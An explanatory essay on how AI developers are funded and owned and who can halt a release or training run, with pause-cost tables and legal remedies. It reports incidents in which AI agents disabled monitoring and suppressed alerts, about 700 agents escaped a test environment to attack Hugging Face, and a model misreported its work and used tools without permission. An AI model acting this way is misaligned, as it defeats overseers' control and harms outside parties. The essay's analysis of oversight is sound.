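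Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, lies between these two. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the American company Comsat began with about 61%. Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit within a year. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed a similar body for AGI in 2025. The leading country might agree to join because it would keep most of the control at first, while other countries would get a share of the benefits and some influence. The comparison is weakest on the American motive for sharing. An international telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, so the United States needed partners, but it can develop AI without most of the countries that would want to join.

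*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which companies would stay in charge. People, funds and governments all over the world could buy shares in one or more AI companies. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product. It would also promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force out foreign shareholders. To make the promise harder to break, a company could put some of its data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the host government took over the company.

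Bostrom thinks this is more realistic than the alternatives because it is close to the present arrangement and relies on property law that investors already trust. A rival country that owned shares would profit from the leading company's success and might be less inclined to race against it.

He also argues that it would be fairer than nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction p of the world's people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing,

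Gini coefficient = 1 − p

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, its ownership would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is also very unequal, but slightly less so.

This comparison leaves out what people pay for their stakes. Citizens would get their stake in a nationalised company through their government, while investors have to buy shares at a price that already reflects the expected profits. If that price is about right, most of the gain goes to whoever owned the company before the sale. People too poor to buy shares get nothing unless a government or charity buys shares for them, as Bostrom suggests.

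Selling shares also doesn't spread control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares carry 1,000, so a thousand founders' shares have as many votes as a million ordinary ones. He would prefer rights to both earnings and votes to be spread widely. Anthropic's listing came close to his model for earnings, since foreigners can buy shares, but its public shareholders decide almost nothing. His plan could raise the money for compute. It is more doubtful that the host government would keep its promises once a company had built something of great military value.

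### When a state owns what it regulates

A government that owns part of a developer may hesitate to restrict it. Axios noted that a stake in OpenAI would give officials an interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. A month earlier, Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) had calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and noted that the government would gain if such companies grew.

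A government's direct financial incentive to allow a release depends heavily on the size of its stake. If officials blocked a release and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is very little for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. If the same 10% fall affected every company in Sanders's fund, the fund would lose $700 billion, or two years of dividends. Voters who had come to expect a $1,000 dividend each year might punish the officials responsible.

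Governments already profit from the companies they regulate, because they tax them. The United States takes 21% of corporate profits, so a 5% stake would add only modestly to its existing financial interest. That is a good reason not to exaggerate the conflict of interest, and also a reason to doubt that the government needs shares at all. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston responded to the July report by saying that the government should just tax the companies.

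Unlike revenue from a general tax, the value of shares depends on a particular company's success. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of the other developers, it might steer contracts towards OpenAI or apply safety rules more strictly to its competitors. Altman's plan for every developer to contribute would reduce this favouritism, but officials would still have an interest in the whole industry's growth. The CFR hosts also worry that officials could use such deals to help the president's friends or family.

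In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. This gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to review for national security risks.

Defenders of public stakes can reply that ownership lets the public influence companies from within. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) says critics overlook the "civic dividends" of such deals. If a public fund elected half of a developer's directors, those directors could insist on a safety delay without waiting for Congress to pass a law. They would also see the company's internal evidence, which regulators often struggle to obtain. But this works only if the government appoints directors who care more about safety than about growth or military advantage. Each new administration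 could also replace them.

A government can separate its role as owner from its role as regulator. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress divided the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. Norway's oil fund may hold no more than 10% of the voting shares in any company, and it can't buy Norwegian shares, so it has no stake in the companies that Norway's government mainly regulates. Sanders cites Norway as a precedent, but his proposed fund would own a 50% stake in America's largest AI companies.

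Cannon would avoid government ownership by giving adults privately managed accounts invested in an index of technology shares. Putting $1,000 in an account for every adult would cost about $270 billion. OpenAI's proposed 5%, divided among the same number of people, would be worth about $158 each. Officials would have no shares to vote and no developer to favour, but millions of account holders might still complain to them if a safety rule caused the index to fall.

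## Who can stop a release or a training run

The last premise of the funding argument is that oversight weakens when a developer changes its structure to raise money. Oversight is the power to learn of a danger, decide what to do about it and enforce that decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but it couldn't enforce his dismissal once the staff threatened to leave.

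The hardest part of stopping a release or training run may be learning that it is dangerous. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If a developer can't always see what its own models are doing, a trustee or charity director who relies on the developer's reports will see even less.

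### Who holds which power

The table lists who can use four powers under each structure and what they would lose by using them. No frontier developer is a cooperative, so the cooperative row is hypothetical.

| Structure | Inspect the models | Delay a release | Halt training | Remove the chief executive | What they lose by acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded charity (Ai2) | Management and the board | The board | The board | The board | Perhaps a donor's support |
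| PBC under nonprofit control (OpenAI) | Management; the Foundation's safety committee | The chief executive; the committee can overrule him | The chief executive or the company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The company's board | For the Foundation, part of a fortune held mostly in OpenAI shares |
| PBC with a trust (Anthropic) | Management; outside evaluators it has invited in | Management, subject to the board | Management, subject to the board | Four of seven directors, of whom the trust can choose only three alone | For trustees, no money; for founders, part of stakes worth over $20 billion each |
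| Unit of a larger company (Google DeepMind) | The unit's managers and the parent | The parent | The parent | The parent | Ground to rivals, but little of the parent's revenue |
| Company a founder controls (Meta) | Management | Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg | In effect, only Zuckerberg himself | Part of his own fortune |
| Cooperative | Management and the members' board | The members' board | The members' board | The members' board | A better model for the members' own use |
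| State-owned developer (Humain) | Management and officials | Officials | Officials | Officials | Economic or military advantage |

Chief executives make most decisions about whether to stop a release or a training run, unless somebody overrules them. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Stokel-Walker notes that Altman or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board.

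The people with the least money at stake in a release often know the least about the model. Anthropic's trustees lose no money if a model comes out late, but they have no part in daily management. The founders know far more about the models, but they own a large part of the company.

OpenAI's charity kept most of its powers when it took investors' money, but using them became much more expensive. A three-month delay that would have cost the charity very little in 2016 could now take billions of dollars off the value of its shares.

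### What a pause would cost Anthropic

A compute bill fixed in advance doesn't fall when a developer stops work. How much this matters depends on what the developer stops. If it delays a new model but keeps selling the old ones, revenue continues but may stop growing. If it halts training, revenue isn't affected at first, but every later model is late. If it withdraws a product, the revenue from that product ends at once.

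Take Anthropic and a wait of 60 to 90 days. Write c for the compute it has committed to pay for each day, x for its other daily costs and r for its daily revenue:

cash used = days × (c + x − r)

The $70.7 billion of compute due in the twelve months after September 2026 comes to about $194 million a day. Other costs of $22 billion a year add about $60 million a day. Third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion was about $185 million a day.

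| What happens | Daily revenue | Cash used in 60 days | Cash used in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model is late and customers stay | $185 million | $4.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| A new model is late and a quarter of revenue goes to rivals | $139 million | $6.9 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Anthropic withdraws everything it sells | None | $15.2 billion | $22.9 billion |

Anthropic had $131 billion in October and expected to net about $117 billion from its November share sale, for a total of roughly $248 billion. A complete withdrawal for 90 days would use only about 9% of that. If the withdrawal continued and the bills rose as scheduled, the money would last a little over two years.

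Anthropic would use the cash in the first row even without a pause if its revenue stayed flat, so the cost of a delay is the growth it misses. If the new model would have raised revenue by 47% from its first day, as much as revenue grew in the whole third quarter, waiting would cost $5.2 billion to $7.8 billion in lost sales.

Halting training would save little, because Anthropic would still owe for the chips. Training and research took about 60% of its compute spending in 2025. If that share held, a 90-day halt would leave it paying $10.5 billion for capacity it had meant to use for training. But Anthropic has been short of compute, so it could probably use much of the freed capacity to serve customers and rent less compute at short notice.

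The example is slightly too strict in treating the whole bill as unavoidable. The minimum-spend contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft run for years, and their minimums come to about $36 billion a year if spread evenly over the time left. If Anthropic used none of that capacity for 90 days, it might have about $9 billion of spending to make up by 2033 or 2036. Rent for leased equipment is less flexible. A long withdrawal could also trigger the revenue and default terms in Anthropic's financing agreements.

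So the compute bill does not rule out a wait of this length at Anthropic in December 2026. A pause would be harder for a developer with a large funding gap, such as the $85 billion OpenAI expects in 2028. If OpenAI paused that year, it would have to ask investors for even more money while it had less to show them. Investors could then end the pause by refusing to pay for it, although none of them can appoint a director.

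### What developers have done

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

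Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons publicly. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that she wants OpenAI's models to be safe inside the company as well as in users' hands.

This decision is strong evidence that a developer that depends on investors can still hold back a model it has paid to build. It is weaker evidence about the charity's oversight, because the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. The decision was also easier than holding back a model that customers loved and that endangered only people who didn't use it. OpenAI could keep selling its older models, and few customers want software that misreports its own work. California's attorney general had also announced an investigation of the company that same month.

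*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause under certain conditions. It replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and goals that it described as ambitious but nonbinding. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

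Nine months later, Anthropic on its own postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, though it continued smaller research projects that would make up part of the lost time.

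In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by one company alone. The November delay shows that this reading was too strong or that the company changed its mind. But the delay was only six weeks, which is a small departure from the business plan he found in the prospectus. According to him, the plan was built on using AI to develop better AI, and the prospectus warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed.

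### Amodei's proposal for waits by law

Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking Congress for rules that would bind every frontier developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
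- Evaluators from outside would work within each company, with roughly the access of an employee.
- After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.
- The government could block the training or use of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

The proposed wait is narrower than the pause in the example above. It restricts how a developer may use a new model in its own research, but does not stop the developer from selling the model. The wait would therefore cost little revenue at first, so the compute bill is a weak argument against it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

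Critics who want a slowdown think these waits are too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

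The forecasting group's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In the same modelling, the six-week delay in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up its own development. Lifland would rather limit how much compute developers may use for AI research, and thinks a long enough slowdown probably needs an agreement with China.

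Häggström (2026) raises a simpler objection in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes Claude might need six more generations to reach a decisive level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

### Money or rivals

Competition seems to explain developers' reluctance to stop better than the cost of compute does. If every frontier developer paused together, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers, but its customers would have no better developer to switch to. By the figures above, it would use about $6 billion of cash in 90 days, which it could easily afford. If instead Anthropic's compute were free and it paused while its rivals kept working, it would still lose customers, researchers and influence over the industry.

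Statements by Anthropic's leaders also fit rivalry better than cost as an explanation. Kaplan cited competitors, not costs, as the reason for dropping the commitment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part. However, executives may find it more comfortable to blame competitors than to admit that they need the revenue.

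The stock market's reaction is better evidence, because investors had no reason to flatter anybody. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay costs the company little. Still, if investors had been forcing the company to hurry, they would probably not have welcomed the news.

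Google DeepMind is further evidence against money as the main cause. Its parent pays for its compute, and it races anyway.

Rivalry and compute costs make each other worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". Developers sign large compute contracts partly to keep up with rivals, and once they have signed, they can't afford to fall far behind. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period in which customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth, a developer that paused alone for a long time could lose the revenue it needs to pay its fixed compute bill.

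Rivalry therefore seems to be the main cause, and compute costs raise the stakes. OpenAI would have had competitors in 2026 even if donors had paid for everything. The fifth premise is the stronger claim that the cause is the change in structure that compute costs bring about.

But the need for capital gave people inside these companies large stakes that could lose value in a pause. R&D World noted in June 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the company wrote that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. A few months later, Anthropic's employees held stakes worth hundreds of billions of dollars on the stock market.

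### Attorneys general and the suit against OpenAI

Outsiders who own no part of a developer can sometimes stop it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won conditions on OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controls the company. California's latest action against OpenAI doesn't depend on the charity's control.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the site for roughly two and a half days. The complaint called this "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

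Bonta relies on two laws that also apply to ordinary companies. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a "public nuisance", meaning something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

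The size of that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. With two defendants, it would be $400,000 for 80 violations, a negligible sum for OpenAI, or $5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of a million misled users. An order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

The suit also shows how late outsiders can learn of a danger. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta had the legal power to demand the larger number but got it only after the attack. He is also suing the Foundation, the charity that is supposed to supervise the company, which suggests he doesn't regard the Foundation as an independent check.

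Courts move slowly, and a judge may hesitate to decide which experiments are safe, so a lawsuit is a poor way to stop a particular training run. Lawsuits are mainly useful for making the next developer more careful.

Securities law gives a different kind of protection by requiring listed companies to publish their serious risks, though mainly those that could cost investors money. Bracy and Orson Aguilar warn that the US regulator has proposed requiring less disclosure from the most highly valued companies that go public. If the proposal is adopted, the developers with the largest compute bills could disclose the least.

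### The export order of June 2026

The US government has forced a developer to withdraw models it had already released. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

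*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5's vulnerabilities. Whether or not the criticism was fair, the government enforced its decision within a day without a seat on Anthropic's board, and the founders' votes and the trust made no difference.

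The order also tested whether a frontier developer can survive withdrawing a product. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the following quarter, but this doesn't show what a longer withdrawal would do, because the order ended on June 30 and the company could sell other models in the meantime.

Investors can't easily plan for this kind of intervention. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the dispute would be over within 48 hours, which was wrong, and that something similar would happen six weeks later. He also warned of a "chilling effect", since OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. People who worry about dangerous releases might welcome some of that caution, but officials could use an unpredictable power to punish a company they disliked.

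Amodei would let the government block models only through a defined process. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects the judgments to be disputed under any process because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well.

### Suppliers as a brake

A cloud company could stop a training run by switching off the chips. But Amazon, for example, would risk both its income from Anthropic and its stake in the company. SpaceX has no such stake, but it competes with Anthropic and might end its contract for reasons unrelated to safety. Its 90-day notice period would also be far too long in an emergency.

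Suppliers lack information as well. A company that rents out chips can see how many its customer is using, but it may have no right to look at the model or the test results. It could learn of a danger only if the developer or a regulator told it.

### Remedies that do not depend on ownership

Several reforms would strengthen oversight whoever owned the developer, but each has a weakness.

Evaluators embedded in a company could learn of dangers before a release by reading internal test results and talking to staff, instead of waiting for a subpoena afterwards. Anthropic has already let some evaluators in. The main objection is that they can warn of a danger but have no power to stop it, and a company that invited them can also ask them to leave. A law could give them a right of access and require them to report serious dangers to an agency, but they would still depend on the agency to act.

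If developers disclosed their supplier contracts, outsiders could see whether a pause would trigger a default or cause promised money to be withheld, which they often can't see now. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that a deal between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the securities regulator. Companies object, with some justification, that publishing prices would help their rivals. But a developer could keep its prices secret and still publish the terms relevant to a pause, which are those on revenue targets, late payment and termination.

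Developers could also negotiate the right to postpone payments or cancel some capacity if an agency ordered them to pause for safety reasons. In the example above, 90 days of committed compute comes to $17.4 billion. Postponing that sum for a year at 9%, the rate on Broadcom's rent notes, would cost about $1.6 billion, which a developer would fear much less than a default.

Suppliers would have good reason to resist the clause, since they rely on the rent to repay their lenders for the chips. A developer that had run out of customers might also call its difficulties a safety pause, so an outsider should decide when the clause applies. Suppliers would probably charge more for the clause, making it harder to get for developers with little money, who would need the protection most.

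Liability would make carelessness expensive while leaving developers free to decide how to run their companies. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with every safety law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own. A court can order a developer to pay only after the harm has happened.

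None of these remedies removes the advantage a rival gains while one developer waits. Requiring every developer in a country to wait would remove that advantage among them. Amodei's proposed law would do this for American developers, but Chinese developers would not have to wait.
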